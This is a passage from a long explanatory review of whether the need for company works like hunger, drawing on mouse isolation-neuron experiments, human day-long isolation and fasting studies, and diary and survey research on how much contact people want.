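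Switching on the isolation neurons made group-housed mice interact more, even though they should already have had enough company. Mice avoided a chamber where the light activated these cells, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. Silencing the neurons either before or during the reunion reduced the rebound after isolation. The activity of these cells is therefore one cause of social seeking.

In another test, the researchers used light to activate the isolation neurons of a group-housed mouse for 5, 10 or 20 minutes while it was briefly alone. They then switched off the light and introduced a companion. The mouse interacted more than usual, and longer activation produced a larger effect. The activation had created a need for social contact that persisted after the light was off.

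A mouse keeps seeking contact well into a reunion even though her isolation neurons go quiet soon after it begins, so their activity must leave some lasting change elsewhere. Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal within the brain, may help produce that change. Liu and colleagues found that isolation activated oxytocin neurons in a nearby part of the hypothalamus. Stimulating those neurons during isolation increased the later rebound in social contact, while inhibiting them or blocking oxytocin receptors reduced it.

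The reunion neurons had the opposite effects. Most of them are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so they could turn those cells off when company arrives. Activating them reduced the rebound in isolated mice, and mice preferred the chamber where these neurons were activated. Silencing them during a reunion did not make the rebound larger, so the experiment shows that reunion neurons can produce satiation, but not that satiation depends on them. The researchers may have silenced too few of the cells, or the brain may have other ways to end the search for company.

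In this experiment too, the unpleasantness of isolation was separable from the drive to seek company. When the researchers activated only the isolation neurons' connections to the habenula, a region involved in negative emotion, mice avoided the light but were no more sociable.

### An alarm without a stored target

The results show that mice have neural mechanisms for seeking company after a shortage and for stopping once they have had enough. A setpoint would also require a target level of contact that the brain compares with the contact received, and neither group of neurons obviously represents one.

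The circuit that Liu and colleagues propose could make a mouse look for company when alone and stop after a reunion without any part of its brain representing an ideal amount of company. Contact activates the reunion neurons, which inhibit the isolation neurons. When contact stops, the inhibition ends, the isolation neurons fire and a need for company builds up. Similarly, some trains have a handle that triggers an alarm when the driver stops pressing it, but the handle has no setting for how many hours a day it should be pressed.

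The differences between strains show what it would take to find a setpoint for social contact. After three days alone, FVB and C57 mice had similar numbers of isolation neurons, but the neurons were more active in FVB mice. Suppose the drive for contact equals a sensitivity multiplied by the gap between the setpoint and actual contact. A C57 mouse with a setpoint of 4 hours a day and a sensitivity of 1 would have a drive of 4 in complete isolation. An FVB mouse could have a drive of 8 because its setpoint is 8 hours and its sensitivity is 1, or because its setpoint is 4 hours and its sensitivity is 2. Complete isolation can't distinguish these explanations, but four hours of company a day could, because the first FVB mouse would still have a drive of 4 and the second would have none. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Dulac suggests that the strains' neurons may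 differ in how easily they fire or in how they connect. The first would be a difference in sensitivity.

Neither experiment tested the model's prediction that animals avoid a surplus of company, because neither gave mice more company than they wanted and then let them leave. However, activating the reunion neurons in group-housed mice had no effect on their social interaction. If activity in these neurons could signal too much company, it should have made the mice withdraw. Group-housed mice interact relatively little in these tests anyway, so a further drop might have been hard to detect, but the result fits a system that corrects only for too little company better than one that also corrects for too much.

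When a mouse stops seeking contact may also depend on more than whether its need is satisfied. Reunion triggered the release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. When the researchers infused a drug that keeps dopamine active there for longer, the mice sought more contact during the rebound, even though they had been alone for no longer than before. This fits Matthews and Tye's view that animals can seek company for pleasure as well as from need. The drug experiment lasted only minutes, so it does not show whether mice would keep seeking more company from day to day.

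### Touch as the satisfying input

A homeostat must detect what it regulates. To find out how mice detect company, Liu and colleagues divided a cage with a slotted barrier, leaving one mouse on one side and two of her sisters on the other. She could hear and smell but not touch them. After three days her rebound was about as large as if she had lived in a separate cage. Sight seemed to matter little, since ordinary FVB mice are blind and a sighted version of the strain had a similar rebound. Mice that could not detect certain pheromones also behaved normally.

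Mice given a drug that dulls touch kept interacting for longer at a reunion, as though the contact was less satisfying. This also helps to suggest that the rebound fades because the mice are satiated. If it faded because they got tired or the reunion lost its novelty, dulling their sense of touch should not prolong it.

Mice that had lacked certain touch neurons throughout their lives showed a smaller rebound after isolation. This is compatible with the drug result because the two manipulations affected different stages. The drug acted at the reunion, when a mouse used to normal touch was trying to satisfy her need. The genetic change also acted before and during isolation. A mouse that has never felt much contact loses less of it when her companions are removed.

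The researchers also tested the effect of touch without a companion, using two plastic tunnels, one bare and one lined with soft cloth. After a day alone, FVB mice went through the cloth tunnel more often than the bare one. Group-housed mice did not have this preference. In another test, isolated mice went through tunnels lined with fake fur 30 times over about ten minutes, and then sought less contact with a cagemate than they had before. Bare tunnels did not have this effect, so exercise alone does not explain it. In recordings, the soft tunnels inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and activated about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

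The experiment recalls Harry Harlow's work in the 1950s, in which infant monkeys separated from their mothers clung to a cloth substitute and largely ignored a wire one. In both cases the animal responded to a sensation that normally comes from contact with other animals. Soft pressure against the fur is a reliable sign to a wild mouse that other mice are near, but in a laboratory fake fur can partly satisfy the need for company while the mouse is still alone. Steve Chang, a Yale neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that sensory cues could almost "override the system".

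Touch may not be the whole explanation. The neurons responded differently to a familiar sister than to an unfamiliar female, although a mouse can touch either. The mice may have touched the stranger less, or their brains may combine touch with information about who is there. Touch may also matter less in some strains, since C57 mice showed no preference for the cloth tunnel, even after longer isolation.

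We can learn little about approval from these findings. When a mouse huddles against her sister, the sister gets contact, but there is no reason to think the huddling expresses a good opinion of her. People usually praise each other in words, often without touching. If people have a similar circuit and it depends on touch, even a hundred compliments by text message might not affect it. Social rank is the closest thing to esteem in these experiments, but the researchers used it only to explain differences between mice and did not test whether mice seek it or can have enough of it.

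### The comparison with hunger

The strongest reason for comparing company with food is that, for both, one group of neurons promotes seeking and another helps to end it. The arcuate nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, contains AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, and POMC neurons, which promote fullness. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* reports that well-fed mice eat as if starving when researchers stimulate their AgRP neurons, and that adult mice stop eating and die when researchers destroy those neurons. Activating the isolation neurons had a similar effect to stimulating AgRP neurons, making mice that already had plenty of company seek more.

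Hunger circuits receive signals about the body's supplies, such as nutrient concentration, and thirst circuits respond to the concentration of body fluids. Company leaves no equivalent supply in the blood, so the brain has to infer it from the senses, which is why a soft tunnel can reduce the need for company. Some food substitutes stop working once the body detects that it has received no energy. But mice isolated for a whole day with a cloth tunnel still showed a smaller rebound afterwards, so their brains had not learned to disregard the tunnel by then.

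Another difference, which Yuki Oka of Caltech points out in The Transmitter, is that a mouse will not die from a lack of social interaction as it would from a lack of food, water or sleep. Company still improves its chances of long-term survival, and Oka, who studies thirst and did not take part in the work, thinks that many of the same principles of regulation apply. Dulac's 2025 review also describes similarities and differences between social and physiological needs in behaviour, circuits, molecules and the senses involved.

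The needs for food and social contact also compete. Isolated mice lost weight, and isolation activated neurons in the arcuate nucleus that suppress appetite. When Liu and colleagues stimulated the isolation neurons' connections to that region in mice that had fasted overnight, the mice ate less. If isolation simply increased the desire for every kind of reward, it would not be expected to reduce interest in food. Other brain regions probably help balance the two needs. *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) reviews the role of the lateral hypothalamus, which combines information about the body's energy, threats and other animals.

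In young mice the overlap is even closer. *Age-specific regulation of sociability by hypothalamic Agrp neurons* reports that isolation activates the AgRP hunger neurons from weaning through adolescence, but not in adulthood. Inhibiting these neurons made juveniles less sociable after isolation but did not have this effect in adults. Kaur, in *New Evidence Links Hunger Neurons to Social Needs in Early Life*, attributes the work to Marcelo Dietrich and colleagues at Yale. Reunion with siblings quickly reduced the neurons' activity, but only if the young mice could smell. Unfamiliar adult males did not have this effect. The neurons that respond to isolation, and the senses that end the response, can therefore change as an animal grows up, so a result from adult females cannot be assumed to apply to mice of all ages.

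### Sex, strain and longer isolation

The Harvard researchers have repeated their main findings in their own laboratory. The 2023 preprint of *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* relied mostly on FVB mice, chosen because they react strongly to isolation. The 2025 version added recordings and optogenetic tests in C57 mice, with broadly similar results. It also added the finding that longer activation before a reunion produces a larger rebound. The preprint described the rebound in BALB/c and DBA mice as absent or weak, but the final paper reported a significant rebound in all six strains. The basic pattern is fairly general, but its strength depends heavily on genes, and the most detailed evidence comes from the strain with the largest effect.

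The two laboratories also studied opposite sexes. Tye's group used males, while Dulac's used females because isolated males may fight or try to mate at a reunion, which would make a simple wish for company harder to measure. In Knowable Magazine, Dulac suggests that the brainstem and hypothalamic neurons are probably parts of the same system. Her group found that reunion neurons send connections to the dorsal raphe. The isolation neurons might register the shortage, while the raphe neurons make a companion more attractive once the mouse finds one. That would explain why the isolation neurons go quiet at contact and the raphe neurons become more active. Recording from both sets of neurons in the same animals, male and female, would be a good test.

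Sex may matter even more when isolation lasts for weeks. Tye told Knowable that males become antisocial after two weeks alone, whereas the females she has begun to study grow more and more sociable. Liu told Harvard Gazette that mice isolated for more than four weeks start to dislike company, and suggested that being alone has become normal for them. He did not say which sex he meant, and the rebound tests in his team's paper stop at ten days of isolation.

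The disagreement bears on whether the setpoint moves. If long isolation lowers the setpoint because the animal adapts to being alone, females should eventually become less keen on company too. If only males turn hostile, territorial behaviour is a more likely explanation, and there is less reason to think the setpoint has changed.

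## Experiments that isolate people for a day

Healthy volunteers, unlike mice, can say how they feel, though researchers cannot switch their neurons on and off. In these experiments, volunteers spend several hours alone, rate their loneliness and wish for company during the day, and then have a brain scan or do a task on a computer. Tomova, Wang and colleagues tested the comparison with hunger most directly in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (2020). They deprived the same people of company on one day and of food on another.

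### Ten hours alone and ten hours without food

The participants were 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, most of them students at MIT. All had active social lives, because the team excluded anyone who lived alone, felt very lonely or had an unusually small circle of friends. On the isolation day, participants handed over their phones and laptops and each stayed alone in a room from nine in the morning until seven in the evening, with food, puzzles and games such as Tetris. The team did not allow email or fiction, since either might have been a partial substitute for company. On the fasting day, participants had only water for the same ten hours. On the baseline day, they lived as usual until the evening. The order of the days varied from person to person.

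By the end of the isolation day, participants rated their craving for company at 66 out of 100 on average, and 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than they had in the morning. After fasting, their average craving for food was 80. Both isolation and fasting also made people less happy and more uncomfortable. Craving for company varied more between people than craving for food did. People may differ more in how much company they want in a day than in how much food, but the food ratings were also closer to the top of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

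People who craved food more after fasting also tended to crave company more after isolation (r = 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Their ratings for food and company barely matched within a single day of deprivation, which suggests that the correlation doesn't just come from some people giving high ratings to everything. People may therefore differ in how strongly they react to deprivation in general.

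### The midbrain response

At seven in the evening, the participants had a functional magnetic resonance imaging scan, which tracks blood oxygen as a rough guide to brain activity. They looked at captioned pictures of their favourite foods, of strangers enjoying the participants' favourite social activities, and of flowers, which are pleasant but rarely craved. The team was most interested in the SN/VTA (the substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area), a small part of the midbrain rich in dopamine neurons that respond to things that matter for motivation. The team predicted that this area would respond more to the food pictures after fasting and to the social pictures after isolation.

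They located the region in two ways. They had committed in advance to using an anatomical atlas. As an exploratory method, they also selected the 100 small cubes of each person's midbrain that responded most to a new image signaling a chance to win a dollar. The two regions shared at most 30 cubes.

The prediction about food held in both regions, but the one about company held only in the exploratory region. In the anatomical SN/VTA, pictures of company produced no more activity after isolation than after fasting. The P value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, was about 0.5 there and about 0.01 in the exploratory region. The team attributes the disagreement to imprecise measurement, because people who responded strongly in one region usually did in the other. That explanation is reasonable for such a small structure, but the planned test of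 the social prediction still failed.

Comparison with the baseline day complicates the result further. The table gives the average response in the exploratory region above the response to flowers, calculated from the statistical model of Tomova, Wang and colleagues.

| Pictures | Baseline day | After fasting | After isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Company | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

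After ten hours alone, people responded to company as much as on an ordinary day, but less to food. After fasting, they responded to food as much as on an ordinary day, but less to company, although this second drop was not quite statistically significant. People therefore responded more to company after isolation than after fasting almost entirely because fasting lowered their response to it.

The parallel with hunger still holds, because fasting did not raise the response to food above baseline either. Earlier scanning studies had also found that fasting reliably increases the response to food compared with a carefully arranged state of fullness, but not compared with an ordinary day. The team suggests that deprivation narrows the brain's interest to whatever is missing. This differs from the pattern in mice, where the activity of isolation neurons seems to grow with the shortage. If the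 midbrain response measured the size of a social error, ten hours without company should have raised it above baseline. Participants' ratings of their social craving did rise above baseline, even though the midbrain response did not.

After isolation, people who reported more social craving on the last questionnaire before the scan had a stronger SN/VTA response to pictures of company (r = 0.36), a correlation that accounts for about 13 per cent of the differences between people. Ratings given inside the scanner that evening did not correlate with the response (r = 0.05), although in-scanner ratings did on the baseline and fasting days, when nobody had been isolated. The SN/VTA response may therefore reflect how appealing a person generally finds company, as well as any need that built up during the day.

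### How similar to hunger?

Two kinds of craving can activate a region equally while producing different patterns within it, so the team also compared the patterns. They trained a computer program to distinguish responses to food from responses to flowers in scans from the fasting day, then tested whether it could distinguish responses to company from responses to flowers in scans from the isolation day. If the two cravings share a pattern, a program trained only on food should do better than chance on company. It was right 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, or about 19.5 correct answers out of 36 instead of 18.

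On the baseline day, when participants were not deprived of anything, the program scored 53.4 per cent. Only the score after isolation passed the team's strict threshold for significance, but the two scores did not differ significantly. The program may have learned something that attractive food and company have in common even when people aren't craving them.

A second comparison, in which the team directly measured how alike the patterns were, gave better support. The response to company after isolation resembled the response to food after fasting more than it resembled the response to food on the baseline day (P = 0.025, one-sided test). But participants were uncomfortable and unhappy on both days of deprivation, and this shared discomfort might have made the patterns alike. A further comparison helps to rule this out because it used only those two days. The response to food after fasting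 resembled the response to company after isolation more than it resembled the response to food when the same people were isolated but well fed. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.08).

The similarity that gives the paper its title was confined to one small region in the midbrain, and elsewhere the two cravings looked different. In the striatum, which receives much of the midbrain's dopamine, fasting mainly affected the response to food in the nucleus accumbens, while isolation affected the response to company in the caudate nucleus. Food craving involved the anterior cingulate cortex, and social craving involved the orbitofrontal cortex. A whole-brain search found no area where the two effects overlapped. Some separation is expected because seeking food and seeking company require different actions, and mice also have separate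 neurons for hunger and isolation.

The link to the mouse experiments is also looser than it may appear. When the McGovern Institute at MIT announced the results, it described the human substantia nigra as a likely evolutionary relative of the dorsal raphe nucleus. But the other half of the region in the human scans is the ventral tegmental area, and in the mice, isolation strengthened connections in the dorsal raphe but not in the ventral tegmental area.

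Even if loneliness resembles craving, that would not show that company is a homeostatic need. The SN/VTA also responds when addicts crave drugs such as cocaine, for which people have no natural setpoint. *The Neurobiological Craving Signature (NCS) predicts social craving* (Defendini Cortes, Tomova and Koban, 2026) reported that a pattern of brain activity developed to predict cravings for drugs and food also predicts social craving and responds to isolation. This is a more demanding test than training and testing a program on the same 40 brains, because the pattern was learned from other cravings in other people. But it also suggests that loneliness is like craving in general, which includes some cravings that are notoriously hard to satisfy.

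Unlike many other cravings, hunger ends with a meal. The 2020 experiment did not test whether social contact ends the craving for company in the same way. The team scanned participants straight after isolation and did not scan anyone again after they had seen friends. The closest evidence of satiation was the lower response to company on the fasting day, but those participants were hungry, and the team had not controlled how much company they had. The mouse experiments, by contrast, followed the animals through a reunion. NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation*, a summary from a US government health research centre, lists as a vital next question how much and what kind of contact would end the craving response. An experimenter could scan people after ten hours alone, let half of them spend an hour with friends and the other half an hour with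 a good film, and scan everyone again.

### Does isolation reliably produce craving?

No laboratory seems to have published a direct repeat of the 2020 scans with new volunteers. Two later experiments repeated the ratings, with different results.

Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, had 30 young women each spend three eight-hour days physically alone in a laboratory room in Vienna. On the baseline day they had meals and four half-hour phone or video calls with friends and family. They had only the meals on the isolation day and only the calls on the food deprivation day. This is a closer comparison than the one at MIT, where isolated people sat in a laboratory but fasting people could go about their lives.

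Averaged over the day, isolation raised loneliness by 13 points out of 100 and the desire for contact by 14, compared with baseline. Going without food raised hunger by 33 and the desire for food by 35. Isolated women were no hungrier than at baseline, and women who had gone without food did not want company more than at baseline. This is evidence against the idea that isolation simply makes people want everything more.

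The adolescents whom Tomova, Towner and colleagues isolated in Cambridge for up to four hours did not fit the pattern. The team had predicted that they would become lonelier and crave contact more. Loneliness rose sharply, by about one standard deviation (the typical spread between people) when they had no phones, but social craving did not rise. Four hours should have been long enough for it to rise, because in Vienna the desire for contact climbed by nearly 4 points an hour during isolation, or about 15 points over four hours. The Cambridge participants were younger, 16 to 19, and took part during the pandemic, when distancing rules were still in force and they may have grown used to seeing fewer people.

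In these adolescents, the unpleasant feeling grew with no detectable increase in the wish for company, which the feeling should produce according to the signal account. The mouse experiments showed a similar separation between the feeling and the wish for company.

### Energy and fatigue

The women in Vienna also became tired. Isolation lowered their energy ratings by 1.7 points on a scale from 4 to 20, and food deprivation lowered them by 1.3. Fatigue rose by similar amounts in the two conditions. Stijovic and colleagues found that the data were about nine times as likely if the two kinds of deprivation caused equal fatigue as if they did not, and nearly four times as likely if they lowered energy equally as if they did not. This is surprising because the isolated women had eaten normally. Boredom explained only part of the effect.

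Going without food worsened the women's mood and lowered their heart rate, but isolation did neither. Isolation also had no detectable effect on how stressed or anxious they felt or on their levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

Stijovic and colleagues suggest that lower energy could be part of a homeostatic response to a lack of company. Conserving energy might make sense when there is nobody to share work or watch for danger. But a homeostatic response should help correct the shortage, and fatigue seems more likely to prolong it. The researchers also cite evidence that tired people are less inclined to start social interactions and feel lonelier, so isolation and fatigue can reinforce each other. Lower energy may simply be a side effect of isolation.

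### Whether calls and messages help

On the Vienna baseline day, participants had four half-hour calls, but their desire for contact still rose by about 1.5 points an hour. Without calls, it rose by about 3.7 points an hour. Over eight hours, that comes to about 12 points with calls and 30 without, so two hours of conversation prevented roughly three-fifths of the increase. Meals were much more effective against hunger, which did not rise significantly on the baseline day.

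The calls may have been too short or too poor a substitute for meeting in person. In the social homeostasis model, either would leave the same shortfall in social contact. Adding a fourth day with four half-hour visits would help show which explanation is right. If the visits kept the desire for contact from rising, the problem with the calls was their quality, not their length.

The Cambridge adolescents could use their devices as much as they liked in one of their two sessions. On average they spent 47 per cent of that time in contact with others, nearly always by instant message, and only a handful made voice or video calls. Their loneliness rose by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 1.04 in the session without devices. Boredom rose less than half as much with devices as without, which strengthens the suspicion that the devices helped partly as entertainment. A session with offline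 games but no internet connection would show how much of the benefit came from entertainment.

Positive mood fell by the same amount in both sessions. The University of Birmingham's *Teen Loneliness Triggers Reward-Seeking Behaviour*, a press statement about the study, concludes that virtual interaction offers some protection but cannot fully replace in-person contact in sustaining mood. The experiment did not compare the two, because no session included in-person contact. Four hours in a small room might have lowered participants' mood even with a friend there. The evidence that virtual interaction partly relieved loneliness is stronger, since the two sessions came in random order and differed mainly in access to devices. That evidence is limited to an afternoon of isolation and to people messaging friends they would soon see again.

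### Seeking and learning about rewards

Craving ratings are only self-reports, so the adolescents also did a task in which they repeatedly decided whether to press a button rapidly for ten seconds to earn points worth a few pence. Successful presses also brought up pictures of either landscapes or people enjoying themselves together. The team had planned to count how often participants accepted the work, but 15 of the 40 accepted every offer in at least one session, so the team measured how quickly they decided instead.

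Participants decided faster after total isolation than after isolation with devices, especially when the reward was large and came with social pictures. Those whose loneliness differed more between the two sessions also tended to differ more in speed, but only when the pictures were social (r = −0.45, compared with −0.03 for landscapes). This suggests that loneliness has some specific link to social rewards. But a faster decision is weak evidence of stronger motivation when people would have accepted the offer anyway.

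In a second task, participants chose between two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, with the odds swapping every seven turns. They saw a plus sign or a smiling face when they won, and a zero or a neutral face when they lost. Isolation did not change how often participants chose the better machine. After total isolation, they were quicker to leave the previously better machine after the first swap, but not after later ones. *The developing adolescent brain*, a later review, presents the greater sensitivity to reward as a replication of rodent findings. This is only partly right, because adolescent rodents reared in isolation tend to persist with the old choice after a swap.

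The team also estimated each participant's learning rate, which measures how much a single outcome changes what someone expects next time. After both isolation sessions, participants probably learned faster from a neutral face when they had hoped for a smile. Messaging friends did not remove this effect. The 2023 preprint, *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward responsiveness in human adolescents*, had reported that virtual contact reduced learning from social feedback, but the analysis produced implausibly large effects, and the published paper dropped that method as biased.

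A smile for choosing correctly is closer to approval than to company. If the result holds up, a few hours without contact may make people more sensitive to signs of approval or its absence. The result does not show that company would satisfy a wish for approval. The faces were anonymous images on a screen. The isolation session was compared with a baseline session that always came first.

*Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents*, a companion paper from the same experiment, reports that sensitivity to threats also increased. A person who has been alone for an afternoon may be more alert to many important things, both good and bad, not just to company.

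### Days alone during lockdown

Stijovic and colleagues used phone surveys from the first pandemic lockdown, in April and May 2020, to test whether the effects on energy occur outside the laboratory. They compared days when people in Austria, Italy and Germany reported no social interaction from morning to early evening with days when they reported at least one interaction. Of 951 participants, 87 had at least one complete day of each kind.

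People were lonelier on the days without contact, by about 4 points out of 100, but they wanted contact about 3 points less, although the team had predicted they would want it more. The desire for contact fell by 6.5 points in people who generally enjoyed company and did not fall in those who were less sociable. Energy did not fall overall, but it fell in the more sociable participants and in those who lived alone, who were also the only ones to become significantly lonelier.

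In the laboratory, the experimenters chose which day each woman would spend without contact, but people in lockdown could still phone someone, so they often went without contact on days when they did not want any. Someone who wakes up tired and unsociable makes no calls, and then reports low energy and little desire for contact on an isolated day. The team acknowledges that causation may run this way, at least for energy. This would also explain why the sociable participants showed the largest effects, since a person who usually calls her friends must feel unusually withdrawn to go a day without doing so.

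Other possible explanations are that loneliness made people wary of others, or that having a conversation makes people want more. The lockdown data cannot separate these explanations, but they do show that the amount of contact people have and the amount they want can rise and fall together. A survey that compares ordinary days can therefore easily miss a need that an experiment detects.

### A voluntary day with a known end

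The main advantage of the laboratory studies is that they avoid this problem by assigning the days. If a person is lonelier on her isolation day than on her baseline day, and the order of the days was random, then the isolation or something that came with it made her lonelier.

However, participants always knew which condition they were in. Researchers took away their phones and asked them every two hours how lonely they felt, which made the expected result fairly obvious. Some of the rise in the ratings could come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Brain scans are much harder to influence in this way, but they provided weaker evidence than the ratings. A better safeguard would be to measure what people do afterwards, such as whether they walk home with a stranger going the same way or take a quieter street.

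The volunteers also knew that they would be free by evening. The Cambridge team varied the finishing time, but only by half an hour. In the MIT experiment, all the volunteers lived with other people and expected to see someone after the scan. Stijovic and colleagues suggest that knowing when isolation will end may explain why it did not raise stress. They cite research on simulated space missions, where a precise end date seems to protect people from the worst effects of isolation. A mouse alone in a cage does not know when its isolation will end. Human experiments may therefore underestimate how distressing isolation is when it has no clear end.

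Volunteering has a similar effect. People who dread being alone are unlikely to sign up, and anyone who finds the isolation unbearable can leave. Chronically lonely people were excluded. Even among the MIT participants, the lonelier ones craved company less after isolation.

A day of complete isolation cannot reveal a person's setpoint either, just as it could not reveal those of the mouse strains. Researchers would have to vary the amount of contact from day to day and find the amount at which each person's craving stops rising. They could also provide more contact than that and see whether volunteers then choose an hour alone over another hour of company.

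## Diary and survey studies of how much contact people want

The amount of company people have varies naturally in everyday life. Researchers can ask people at random moments whether they are alone and whether they want to be, or compare the happiness of those who see others rarely, sometimes and constantly. If contact satiates, people who have had plenty should start to want less.

### Beepers and text messages

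In 1978 Latané and Werner proposed that rats have a "sociostat" that keeps their contact near an optimal level. O'Connor's *Affiliation Motivation in Everyday Experiences* (1993) tested a similar idea in people, and he and Rosenblood published the work in a journal in 1996. In their homeostatic social affiliation model, each person has an optimal range of contact and acts to return to it. The rival theory was Irwin Altman's privacy regulation theory, in which opposing forces pull people towards others and away from them, and no particular balance between the two is ideal.

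Both theories predict that someone who is alone and wants company will look for it, but they disagree about people who already have what they want. Suppose a student is alone at three o'clock and glad to be. On the homeostatic model, she wants solitude because she has had too much company and is still recovering, so she will probably be alone at four as well. On Altman's theory, she has reached a momentary optimum, which itself starts to push her toward company, so by four she should be more likely than chance to be with someone.

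Sixty-six students at the University of Victoria carried beepers for three or four days. About once an hour, when the beeper went off, they wrote down who they were with and whether they would like to be alone. Students who had been happily alone were alone again at the next signal 574 times, compared with about 356 expected by chance. Those who had been happily in company were in company again 745 times, compared with about 496 expected by chance. The pattern weakened with time but was still detectable four signals later. The students were in the situation they wanted 66 per cent of the time.

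This is good evidence against Altman's theory, at least over a few hours, but much weaker evidence for homeostasis. Most social occasions last longer than an hour. A student enjoying a film with friends at eight will probably still be with them at nine, whether or not her brain has a target level of contact. The 1996 paper partly answered this objection by reporting that students were less likely to remain in a situation they disliked than in one they had wanted.

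Hall, in *The Regulation of Social Interaction in Everyday Life*, objects that the original analysis pooled everyone's reports. The same pattern could appear without anyone regulating their contact if one student is usually alone and likes it, and another is usually in company and likes that. Hall texted 62 adults and 54 students five times a day for five days and compared each person's answers with their own average. When people wanted solitude more than usual, they were less likely to be in contact at the next report, typically more than two hours later. Each extra point on a seven-point scale lowered the odds of contact by about 10 per cent. Wishes did not carry over from one evening to the next morning. Roos (2024), in *Social Interactions in Daily Life*, also found that people's social desires influenced their interactions within the same day.

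People act on their wishes for company or solitude, although the effect is modest. But Hall did not replicate the finding about wanted and unwanted situations, the original study's best evidence that satiation matters. A wish can also predict what someone does later without coming from a shortage. Someone who has arranged to meet friends at seven may already be looking forward to company at five. In Hall's data, both contact and the wish for it rose until mid-afternoon and then fell, so a shared daily rhythm could also explain part of the link.

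Hall points out that being in company and wanting to be there is not the same as being satiated. To detect satiation, researchers would have to measure how much contact a person has had and how much she needs. Phone sensors can help measure how much she has had. *Modeling social interaction dynamics measured with smartphone sensors* reports 74,645 interactions among students, who were more likely to join an interaction if they had been in more of them over the previous two hours or the previous day. Satiation should make them less likely to join. But classes bring students together repeatedly whether or not they want company, so their timetables could hide a declining desire for it.

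### Social energy

People may also go home because they are tired. Hall and Davis's communicate bond belong theory holds that people have a limited supply of social energy, prefer interactions that do the most for their need to belong with the least effort, and withdraw when the energy runs out. On this theory, a receptionist who has dealt with complaints all day and had no friendly conversation may want to be left alone that evening because she has run out of energy, even though her need to belong is still unmet.

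In a later test, *Social Bandwidth*, 309 people described interactions and events that had taken a lot of energy, and another 120 reported on 3,092 everyday conversations. Conversations took more energy when people knew their partners less well, and when they felt either more connected or more disconnected afterward. People tended to seek solitude after conversations that took more energy.

Satiation could explain why someone wants to be alone after a conversation that made her feel close to a friend, but it poorly explains why she wants to be alone after one that made her feel cut off, which should have left her need unmet. Fatigue can explain both cases. The evidence is limited because people judged their own energy use, and someone who already wants to leave a conversation may find it more tiring for that reason.

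If fatigue usually ends an evening with others, people don't need a setpoint to stop. As with the mouse that has a settling point, the more company people have, the harder it becomes to continue. An agent that never got tired would lack this reason to stop.

### Does well-being level off or fall?

*Nonlinear effect of social interaction quantity on psychological well-being* (Ren, Stavrova and Loh, 2022) reports six studies, with 161,836 participants, of how well-being changes with the amount of social contact. The studies tested whether more contact brings diminishing returns or whether well-being peaks and then falls (an inverted U), as it should if too much company is unpleasant.

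In the smallest study, an experiment, researchers told 157 American students that a personality test had predicted their future job, and randomly varied whether the job involved rare, moderate or constant interaction. Students expected to be happier in the moderately social job than in the solitary one, but no more or less happy in the constantly social one.

For the other five studies, Ren and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data, one for low amounts of contact and one for high, and estimated where they met. If the relationship were an inverted U, the second line would slope downwards. The table gives each rise as a percentage of the full well-being scale.

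| Participants | Measure of contact | Where the lines met | Rise before and after that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129,228 adults in 29 European countries | How often they met others socially, on a seven-step scale | About once a month | Happiness: 11% per step, then 2% |
| 22,163 American middle-school students | Number of schoolmates they spent time with | About 5 schoolmates | Well-being at school: 2.7% per schoolmate, then 0.4% |
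| 461 online workers, over a week | Hours with others in the past day | 7 hours | Happiness: 1.8% per hour, then none detectable |
| 272 UK residents, over a week | Kinds of people seen in the past hour, such as friends or colleagues | Between 1 and 2 kinds | Happiness: a rise, then none detectable |
| 9,555 Dutch adults, over ten years | How often they spent an evening with family, neighbours or friends | About once a month | Happiness: a rise, then none detectable |

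None of the second lines sloped downwards. In the three studies that measured the main personality traits, including extraversion, the pattern also held regardless of people's scores. *Not "The More The Merrier"* (Luo, Macdonald and Hülür, 2022) likewise reported diminishing returns among 116 older Swiss adults followed for 21 days.

The points where the lines met are not estimates of how much company people need. The Dutch survey left out household members, so a married man who sees friends once a month may still have company every evening. The seven hours in the diary study could include time with anyone. The steps on the European scale are also unequal. Moving from "less than once a month" to "once a month" may add only a few meetings a year, while moving from "several times a week" to "every day" may add more than a hundred.

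It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from the contact itself, since happy people may receive more invitations. The Dutch study partly addressed this by adjusting for each person's earlier well-being, but an illness could still reduce both someone's social life and their later happiness. The job experiment avoids this problem, but it measured only how happy students expected to be.

### Why a surplus might not show up

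The absence of a fall in well-being at high levels of contact is weaker evidence against a setpoint than it seems. Ren and colleagues suggest that people may cut back before they have too much company, since turning down an invitation is usually easier than arranging to meet. If so, a well-functioning regulator would keep people out of the range where well-being falls, so a survey of their ordinary lives would find a plateau.

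Averaging across people can also hide a fall in happiness beyond each person's best amount of contact. Suppose Ana is happiest with four hours of company a day and Ben with eight, and each loses one point of happiness for every hour above or below that amount. At four hours Ana loses nothing and Ben loses four points. At six hours each loses two, and at eight Ana loses four and Ben nothing. The average loss is two points in all three cases, although each of them has a definite best amount. If few people in a study have more than eight hours, the average curve will rise until four hours and then look flat.

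A better test of surplus would put people in company they cannot easily leave. In an experiment O'Connor describes, Zeedyk-Ryan and Smith randomly assigned students on a civil defence course to one of two shelter rooms for about 18 hours. The rooms were the same size, but one held more people. Students in the fuller room had a stronger dislike of interacting, tried harder to be alone and were less interested in seeing one another again. They also had less space each, so the experiment has the same weakness as the studies of crowded mice. But it suggests that people can have more company than they want, even if they usually avoid that situation.

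### Well-being and motivation

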